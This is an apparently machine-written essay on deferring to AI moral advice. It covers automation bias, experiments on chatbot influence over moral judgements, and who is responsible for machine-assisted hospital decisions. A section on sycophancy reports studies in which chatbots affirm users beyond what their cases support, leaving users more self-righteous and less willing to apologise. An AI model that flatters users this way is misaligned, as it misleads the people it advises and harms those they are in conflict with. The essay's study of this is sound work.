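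Deference can also harm other people. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) discusses the philosopher Iskra Fileva's view that everyone has a duty to use their moral reasoning as part of a community's shared effort to get things right. On this view, people who always defer are free-riding on the rest. This objection is stronger against deferring to machines than to friends. People who defer to different friends will make different mistakes and can correct one another, but if a million people defer to the same model, they may all make the same mistake, with few others left to notice it.

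### An emergency, a known bias and a dependent parent

A paramedic with one portable ventilator reaches a crash and finds two people who cannot breathe. An advisory system with a good record indicates which of them to treat. Someone could die if the paramedic insists on an explanation first, and even Howell thinks that normal people should defer in extreme emergencies. The paramedic can go through the reasons at the end of the shift. An ambulance service can also have its crews discuss such choices beforehand, so that in an emergency they act on a conclusion they once understood.

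If the physician has for years treated the patient who is below the threshold, and knows that she is biased in his favour, deferring would show self-knowledge, and thinking harder may not help. Sliwa points out that bias can also distort further reflection, and that people who try to correct for it may overcorrect. Hills also makes an exception for people with biased or otherwise flawed judgement. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and who should sometimes take women's word that a man is sexist.

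A chatbot only partly corrects for a physician's bias, though, because it relies on her description of the case, which her bias may also distort. She would do better to have a colleague write the description.

The third person, Daniel, looks after his mother, who cannot live alone, and has been offered his dream job in another country. He asks a chatbot whether to leave her, and when it says he should, he accepts the answer without asking why. Sliwa's own principle counts against him, because thoughtful advisers disagree about such choices and he has consulted only one.

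But deferring would be a poor way for Daniel to decide even if the chatbot were reliable on such questions. His mother will want to know why he is leaving, and "the chatbot said so" may hurt her more than a selfish reason would. Without the reason behind the verdict, he also won't know what to do next. If leaving was right because she would have good care, he may have to return if the care fails. If it was right because she wanted him to go, he needs to find out whether she still does. And if staying and going are on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense, there is no correct ranking for the chatbot to report, and Daniel has to commit to one. He can still use the chatbot to find out what care would cost, or what other people in his position have come to regret.

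Understanding matters more for Daniel than for the paramedic because Daniel will have to act on his reasons for years, while the paramedic's choice is over in a minute.

### When the machine explains itself

Current chatbots usually give reasons with their verdicts, which might seem to defeat the argument from understanding. Sliwa thinks that people can learn reasons from testimony. For example, someone who is told that her remark was wrong because it was cruel can learn both that it was wrong and why.

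However, a person can also take an explanation on trust. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. The physician might read that later patients have equal claims and repeat this to the family just as she would repeat the verdict. One way to tell whether she has understood it is to change the case. If she learns that another hospital can take tonight's arrivals, she should see without asking the chatbot that the reason for refusal is now weaker. If she has to ask, she has only memorised the explanation.

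Howell imagines a man called Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. He looks up every basic judgement, such as whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain, and derives the rest. He can defend his conclusions at length even though he takes their foundations on trust, but he still seems to lack something. Every explanation eventually reaches a claim that the listener has to find convincing for herself, and Urkel accepts such claims without finding them convincing.

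Some evidence suggests that ordinary users do not weigh the reasons they receive. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that a language model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and may have been less persuasive with absurd ones. Perhaps people only check that an explanation isn't ridiculous. But the dilemmas were everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, and most people already know why they should help. Stated reasons might have more influence on less familiar questions.

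A user who evaluates the machine's reasons depends on it much less. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she got her statistics wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a mistake. An argument from a chatbot can be useful in the same way, even if the model has no beliefs and its stated reasons did not produce its verdict. What the physician learns then depends on her own assessment of the argument.

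### Whether unused moral judgement decays

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of moral abilities through reliance on technology. On her account, people develop these abilities through repeated practice, which includes working out what matters in a given situation. If an adviser does this work, users get less practice. Their judgement may weaken, along with their motivation and the emotional resources they need for hard choices. They then have more reason to consult the adviser next time. Vallor thinks this loss would be worse than losing the ability to read a map, because moral skills are valuable in themselves, not only for their results.

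*Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) discusses a related worry from Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman. Drawing on Aristotle, they hold that exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, so a machine that made decisions for people would take something valuable from them, even if its decisions were fairer than theirs.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's evidence for deskilling is an analogy with navigation, where research has linked habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory. The analogy makes the mechanism plausible but gives little indication of how large the effect is. A driver who always follows GPS gets almost no practice at finding the way, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about two hard choices a year still decides every day whether to keep a promise or tell an awkward truth. The risk is probably greatest for people who consult a machine about nearly every case of one kind, such as a physician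 who uses it for all borderline admissions. A driver soon finds out that she is lost, but a bad moral judgement may never come to light, so the physician might also be slow to notice her decline.

A hospital could test for this by having physicians judge a set of cases without help before it introduces an adviser and again a year later. It could then compare their judgements with those of physicians who had not used one.

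Machines might also improve people's judgement. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention research in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs play. This is encouraging, but the players were learning to win without help, and a game has a clear result to learn from. Yang argues that people cannot offload moral judgement onto machines, because machines cannot bear responsibility, and so have an incentive to stay involved, which would exercise their practical wisdom. That incentive is real but may not be enough, since a busy physician can remain responsible for a decision and still approve the machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

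### Advisers without authority

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think the danger depends partly on how the system is designed. They call a system an "authority machine" if its makers intend users to take its advice at face value, and an "inspiration machine" if it helps users make up their own minds. A person who follows an authority machine may act rightly, but she doesn't need to reflect, and her motives may not improve.

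Like Lara, they make this complaint about Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they may readily trust a machine that applies them, and may feel that they finished their moral work when they set it up. Howell considers this kind of deference less troubling than adopting a new value. Both views could be right, since the mildest form of deference may also be the one that most easily becomes a habit.

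A machine that asks questions is not necessarily an inspiration machine. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an instruction, and a blunt statement can prompt the user to argue. The user's attitude matters as much as the wording, and a designer can influence but not control that attitude. The machine needs enough credibility for people to take its points seriously, but not so much that they stop thinking. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour Socratic assistants for this reason, though they admit that people generally expect an assistant to make choices easier.

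They judge the machine by whether the user becomes a better moral agent, specifically by whether her motives improve. The patients waiting for a bed may care more about whether she makes the right decision. If that is the standard, an authority machine could sometimes be the better design, as it would be at the scene of the crash.

For the physician with one free bed, a compromise between an authority machine and an inspiration machine may work best. The system could ask her for a verdict and her main reason before showing its own. She would then practise her judgement on every case and see where it differs from the machine's, and the patient could still benefit if the machine's was better.

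## Automation bias and sycophancy: what AI advice does to people's judgements

Enoch's case for moral deference assumes an adviser that is usually right. But people also follow machines that are wrong, sometimes with evidence of the mistake in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias. A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A physician who asks a chatbot about her last intensive-care bed could give up a sound judgement because of automation bias, or keep a poor one because the chatbot agrees with it.

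### Acting on bad advice and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias means relying on a machine when the available evidence should have led one to judge otherwise. Van Zyl (2026) describes two such errors in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having contradictory information, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine did not prompt them to.

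Suppose software recommends refusing the patient because it puts her chance of recovery at 28 per cent, but her chart shows that the estimate was based on an out-of-date blood test. The physician makes an error of commission if she has read the chart and refuses the patient anyway. Or suppose a chatbot lists the considerations but leaves out the patients who may arrive tonight. The physician makes an error of omission if she overlooks those patients because the list does, when she would have thought of them without it.

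*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. Consulting GPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70 per cent of the physicians did so. The researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians.

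The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show how much of the difference between its groups came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, and incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

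Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. A hospital would probably not tolerate a 30 per cent error rate for long. But a physician who has followed good advice two hundred times may be even less alert than radiologists who began with ten correct suggestions.

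Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Moral verdicts are also among the hardest outputs to verify. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is hard to verify, and explanations do not reliably help.

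### Justified trust, algorithm aversion and persuasion

Following wrong advice is not always a sign of automation bias. If a system judges borderline admissions better than a physician does, she is justified in trusting it, even though this will sometimes lead her to make a mistake. She shows automation bias only when she follows advice that information available to her, such as the date on a blood test, should have made her doubt.

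Comparing how often people follow a machine when it is right and when it is wrong measures over-reliance better than counting how often they follow it overall. A physician who accepts 95 per cent of the good recommendations and 30 per cent of the bad ones is telling them apart fairly well, while one who accepts 95 per cent of both is either not checking them or unable to check them.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust and undervalue an algorithm's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 to describe how people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A physician might abandon a triage system after one conspicuous error, even though her colleagues make more errors than the system does. Findings vary on how common aversion is. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) cites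 some studies that found aversion, some that found a preference for algorithms, and some that found neither.

Persuasion changes a person's mind through the content of a message. It can be healthy, as when an argument reminds a physician of a patient she had forgotten. An experimenter can distinguish it from automation bias by varying the argument and the stated source separately. If advice changes people's judgements only when it comes with an argument, the argument is probably persuading them. If the same words change their judgements only when they think a machine produced them, the machine's perceived authority matters. If neither the argument nor the source makes a difference, people may be willing to take advice from almost anyone.

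### Over-reliance without an agreed answer

The researchers in the diagnostic trial could measure over-reliance because they knew the right diagnoses. Over-reliance on moral advice needs a different test, because a question such as who should get the last hospital bed has no established right answer to check against.

One way to test the effect of advice is to assign it at random. A researcher could give physicians the same case and toss a coin to decide whether each one reads advice for or against making an exception. The coin toss has no bearing on whether the exception is right. Suppose 70 per cent of those advised to make the exception favour it, compared with 30 per cent of those advised against it. Then at least 40 per cent of the physicians would have reached the opposite verdict if their coin had landed the other way. The true share may be higher, because each physician who reacts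 against the advice offsets one who follows it.

A gap of this kind measures how far the physicians' verdicts depended on the advice rather than on the patient. The physicians may still have been reasonable, since a sensible person gives some weight to an adviser on a close question. But a large gap is worrying if they believe they judged the case for themselves.

Giving physicians random advice mainly detects errors of commission. To detect omissions, the researcher could give some physicians a list of considerations that leaves out later patients, give others no list, and ask everyone to write down what mattered. If the physicians with the list mention later patients less often, the list has led some of them to overlook a consideration they would have thought of unaided. This test requires agreement that later patients matter, but not on how much.

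### Advice with and without an argument

In an online experiment in May 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 Americans random advice on the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Participants read the advice before answering. ChatGPT had written it in December 2022, when it recommended sacrificing one person to save five in some conversations and advised against it in others. The researchers removed the supporting argument from half of the texts, and attributed half to ChatGPT and half to an unnamed "moral advisor".

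| Stated source | Supporting argument | Judged pushing right after advice to push (%) | Judged pushing right after advice not to push (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The advice had a very large effect, and neither the argument nor the stated source made a statistically significant difference to it. This fits Landes and colleagues' finding that a model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none. But the footbridge dilemma is a weak test of whether arguments matter, because the recommendation to sacrifice one person to save five already contains the main reason for doing so, and most people can easily think of the reason against.

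Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice attributed less moral authority to it than others did to the moral adviser, but they rated the advice as more plausible, even though both groups read the same words. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people took the advice because any advice offers relief from an unpleasant choice, and justified it afterwards. If so, people can follow a machine's moral advice while seeing little moral authority in it, and asking them whether they trust AI would be a poor way to measure its influence on them.

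Every participant got advice, so the experiment does not show how far each recommendation moved people from their unaided judgement. ChatGPT has also changed, and Krügel and colleagues report that it later recognised the dilemma and declined to take a side.

Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), compared AI and human advice in four studies. One study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to do so, while advice to maximise the good had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the footbridge results, where advice to push seems to have been effective. The dissertation covers a wider range of dilemmas, so the footbridge case may be unusual.

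In another of Wolff's studies, on twenty everyday conflicts, both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's choices. When participants simultaneously got conflicting advice from an AI and a human, they went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not by its source. In the last study, participants decided before seeing any advice, and many still changed their minds when it contradicted their decision. Deciding first therefore doesn't fully protect a physician from being swayed.

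Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in any of the studies. Together with Krügel and colleagues' results, this makes a large difference unlikely. It also suggests that "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for people's readiness to follow an AI's moral advice, because they seem just as ready to follow a human stranger's. In practice, chatbots differ from human advisers because they are always available and one model can advise millions of people.

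Whether AI advice changes a person's moral judgement may depend more on how unsure they are about the question than on how much they trust AI. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan to judge the footbridge dilemma and a version in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch. Each participant then read an argument from ChatGPT against the verdict they had just given. In the footbridge case 37 per cent reversed their verdict, and in the switch case 32 per cent did. People who had little confidence in their first answer, or who found the question difficult, were more likely to reverse it, but trust in AI and experience with language models did not predict reversals. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some people may have changed their verdict without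 being persuaded by ChatGPT.

### Shifts that lasted two weeks

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgements lasts beyond the conversation. They used GPT-4o to build two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from outcomes. In the first session, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

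The researchers wanted to measure concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately, because a single count of verdicts treats more of one as less of the other. They used a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a better overall outcome, and in the other ten it does not. If a person rejects a share *I* of the beneficial harms and a share *C* of the others, the scores are:

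- Utilitarian score: *U* = *C* − *I*
- Deontological score: *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that do too little good, but only five of the ten that do enough, has *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. *U* measures how much the outcomes change her verdicts, and *D* measures how often she rejects harm when the outcomes don't determine her verdict. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude people whose answers were entirely utilitarian, because calculating *D* means dividing by 1 − *U*, which is zero when *U* = 1.

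The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average over all participants and sessions and each unit is one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | During the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
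| Outcome-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised its target score by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation and left the other score roughly unchanged. After two weeks, about 72 per cent of the deontological shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian shift remained. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but practice alone cannot explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

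Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. A simpler possibility is that people remembered their earlier decisions on the same 20 dilemmas. New dilemmas in the last session would have better tested whether their principles had changed.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly addresses this. After the discussions, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, and a control group rated them after judging the dilemmas alone. Lyu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the rule-based chatbot changed support by raising people's deontological scores. The estimated changes on a seven-point scale were −0.52 for a right to abortion, −0.43 for compulsory organ donation and −0.31 for allowing torture when interrogating terrorists. The outcome-based chatbot had no clear effect of this kind on any policy.

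The affected policies have little in common politically, but all were new. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. That is plausible, but the estimated effects on policy views are less certain than the shifts in the dilemmas. The estimates cover only the part of the effect that occurs through the deontological score, and something else about the participants could have influenced both that score and their policy views.

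### Why chatbots agree with their users

The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had a fixed position, whereas ordinary chatbots tend to adopt the user's. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or affirm its user beyond what the case supports, and it includes more than accepting false statements. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it has contradicted her words but still told her what she wanted to hear.

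Training on people's approval can encourage sycophancy, because the model learns to produce answers that raters score highly. Suppose raters choose an affirming answer over an equally good critical one 55% of the time. In a common statistical model of such choices, affirmation adds ln(55/45), or about 0.2, to an answer's score. This increase is small, but it can apply in nearly every conversation, so training can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency to affirm.

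Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, argue that training has probably already had this effect. They measured how often models affirm people and what happens when they do, but did not test the training itself. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, users' actions were affirmed 49 per cent more often than by humans. The models also affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

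The Reddit comparison makes people look stricter than they are. The researchers chose posts that the community had condemned, so the human approval rate was zero by design, and people on that forum expect to argue. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used online workers as the baseline, but a friend hearing the same story may be more lenient than either group.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise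 repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

The affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Of these results, this is the closest to an error of omission, because the user asks for an outside view and the chatbot leaves out the person she quarrelled with. She then becomes less inclined to make amends, though Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the missing perspective caused this.

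Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. Some called the model objective or honest when it had only repeated their own view. People thought less of the same reply when it was labelled as AI-written rather than human, but the label did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgement. Krügel and colleagues found much the same with the footbridge dilemma.

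The experiments compared an adviser that affirmed people with one that criticised them, and had no group without advice, so some or all of the difference could have come from criticism making people more contrite rather than affirmation making them more self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

### A real choice about money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide before a lottery how much of the £97 prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision with real money. Some people discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample had 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

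The model affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87 per cent of chats, and the human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Participants considered the model more sycophantic, but also more rational and trustworthy. The difference in trust was 0.92 standard deviations, so if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the model would have given their adviser the higher trust rating about 74 per cent of the time. The human advisers may have seemed half-hearted by comparison, since they wrote about 65 words per chat and the model wrote 525.

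People donated an average of £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a human and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

These figures do not prove that the advice had no effect. The plausible effects of the model's advice, compared with no advice, range from a fall in donations of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A fall of £10 would cut donations by a third, which would matter a great deal if many people consulted a chatbot before giving. Maier and colleagues found only weak evidence that the two groups were the same.

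When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model apparently adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to, so testing it only with direct questions would have led someone to expect very different advice.

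### Stakes and the adviser's position

The large effects in the moral experiments are compatible with the small differences in donations, partly because people lose nothing by changing a verdict about an imaginary trolley but have £20 less if they win after agreeing to give away another £20. People also have more practice making decisions about money than judging trolley problems. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, what participants intended to give before the chat strongly predicted what they gave after it, whereas Tamura and colleagues found that people who were unsure of their first answer were the easiest to sway.

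The adviser's position probably matters at least as much. Krügel and colleagues' texts and Lyu and colleagues' chatbots consistently favoured one side. GPT-5.5 mostly agreed with the user, which should have little effect on the average donation. If ten people plan to give £10 and ten plan to give £50, affirming all of them leaves the average at £30. Each person may become more certain without changing how much they give. Cheng and colleagues could detect a change because they asked people how sure they were of being in the right, and compared affirmation with criticism.

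Advice can sway people even when the stakes are real. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which people made decisions that affected their pay. Advice to be dishonest made them more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a human.

The same distinction applies to evidence about everyday life. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues studied people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), participants later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. These reports don't show how much the AI changed what people did. A person who wants to leave her job may describe it so gloomily that the chatbot advises her to leave, and then truthfully report that she followed its advice. To find out whether she would have left anyway, researchers would have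 to assign advice at random or compare people who got advice with people who got none.

The physician's choice about the last bed has features of both kinds of experiment. The stakes are real but fall mainly on the patients, and she finds the question hard, so a chatbot that took a firm position might well sway her. If she reveals that she wants to make an exception, a sycophantic chatbot will probably help her justify it.

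If all the physicians at a hospital consulted a model that always favoured rules, their decisions about borderline patients would shift in the same direction, and the shift might show in the admission figures. If the model instead agreed with each physician, the lenient ones would keep making exceptions and the strict ones would keep refusing them. They would all be more confident than before, but the admission figures would change little.

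## Responsibility and accountability for machine-assisted judgements

Software estimates a patient's chance of recovery at 28 per cent, two percentage points below the hospital's threshold, and recommends refusing her the last intensive-care bed. The physician follows the recommendation, and the patient dies on an ordinary ward. A nurse later notices that the software used an out-of-date blood test. With the current result, the estimate would have been 36 per cent and the patient would have qualified. Her family asks who is responsible, which could mean several things.

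### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do contributed to it. They are blameworthy if they also did wrong and have no justification or excuse. Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision to those it affects. Legal liability is a duty in law to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

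| Kind of responsibility | Who has it in this case |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The physician, the developers who let the software use old results, and whoever was slow to upload the new one |
| Blameworthiness | The physician, if the screen showed the date of the test and she had time to read it. The managers, if they ignored earlier reports of the fault |
| Answerability | The physician for the refusal, and the hospital for the threshold and the choice of software |
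| Legal liability | Probably the hospital, as the physician's employer, and possibly the software's manufacturer |

All these people contributed to the refusal, but the refusal may not have caused the death. Suppose 10 per cent of such patients survive on an ordinary ward and 36 per cent survive in intensive care. Of every 100 on the ward, 90 die, and intensive care would have saved 26 of them, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is 26/90, or about 29 per cent. Many courts require a claimant to show that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm, so the family could lose even though the error is obvious. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate an English patient for a lost chance of recovery.

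A person can be answerable without being to blame. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era?* (Uehiro Centre, 2022) explains that an answerable person owes others an explanation, and that whether she deserves blame depends on how good the explanation is. The physician should explain the refusal to the family even if she could not have known about the blood test.

Liability can also exist without blame. For example, employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64 per cent was above the state's 60 per cent threshold, the victim could recover the full damages from the employer. Under the EU's new product liability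 rules, which cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a claimant has to show that a product was defective but not that its manufacturer was negligent.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. With an ordinary machine, he says, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. But no manual can describe what a machine will do if it keeps learning. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and its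 manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Neither users nor makers have enough control and foresight over some of the outputs of learning machines.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore, when one of these outputs does harm, nobody is to blame.

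Matthias says little about whether the machine could be to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says it could not legally be, because an AI system lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. Robert Sparrow, who made an argument similar to Matthias's about autonomous weapons in 2007, thought holding a machine responsible makes no sense because nobody can punish it.

Many accidents are nobody's fault, so the conclusion is not alarming in itself. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. There is a responsibility gap only when the outcome seems to call for blame. The refusal of the bed seems to call for it, because a colleague who turned the patient away because of an old blood test would have been careless.

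Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks what would be so bad about responsibility gaps even if they exist. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a point about what the words mean. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give practical reasons for concern. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation and have no legitimate target for their resentment. Insurance could compensate victims, and strict liability would restore some of the incentive to be careful. Neither would give victims someone to resent, but they have no legitimate claim to such a person if nobody did wrong.

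Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning existed. When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, each may have a good excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

### Blame for relying on the machine

A person can be to blame for a harm without having foreseen its details. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian he will hit, but he chose to drive and knew the risk. Similarly, a hospital that installs triage software without testing it controls that choice and can foresee that some patients will suffer as a result.

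Matthias briefly considers this kind of statistical foresight, such as knowing that 97 per cent of lifts operate close to their best performance, but dismisses it because it is no guarantee against errors. He is right that it cannot predict a particular error, but it does show what risk the hospital is imposing on its patients. This is enough to make the hospital's decision to use the software careful or careless.

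But if the software misjudges fewer borderline admissions than physicians do, the hospital should probably use it, even though the patients it misjudges may have nobody to blame. Medicine already has this gap in accountability, since laboratory tests with known error rates also harm patients without anyone being at fault.

The physician's reliance on the system should be assessed separately. *Diffused responsibility*, which discusses clinical decision support, describes a hypothetical clinician who fundamentally disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before. That is a reasonable excuse if she disagreed on a hunch, but a poor one if she had seen the date on the blood test, because the system's record was no reason to ignore specific evidence of a mistake.

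### Duties assigned in advance

A hospital can prevent many gaps in responsibility by assigning duties beforehand. It could make one person responsible for checking that test results reach the software on time, another for reviewing refusals every month, and a named consultant for explaining them to families. Anyone who neglected one of these duties would be at fault, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. Matthias rejects the simplest duty, having an expert check every output, because some machines are meant for places without experts, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote rural areas. An intensive-care unit does have experts, but they may not have time to check every output.

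Lawmakers can assign responsibility too. Nguyen and colleagues report that in some discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault.

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. This seems plausible for answerability and liability, since a hospital manager can promise to explain the software's mistakes and the hospital can promise to pay for them. It is much less plausible for blame. Announcing that she takes full responsibility does not mean the manager did anything wrong, and a patient's family that wants to blame the guilty person may feel that she is covering for someone.

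Assigning a duty also requires someone to hold it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps running after its owner is gone. If the system or the world then changed, nobody would have a duty to notice.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology, even though they may have had little control over it.

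One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators made their mistakes because of the control room's design and because managers had put off repairs.

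Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided the following year that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that almost always drove itself, and had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. A person who is at fault can still be in a moral crumple zone if she is blamed more heavily than her share of control justifies.

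Nguyen and colleagues tested where blame goes when it cannot stay with the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI system leaked a manuscript, and to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors started with the same percentages in the manuscript case but changed them differently:

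| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

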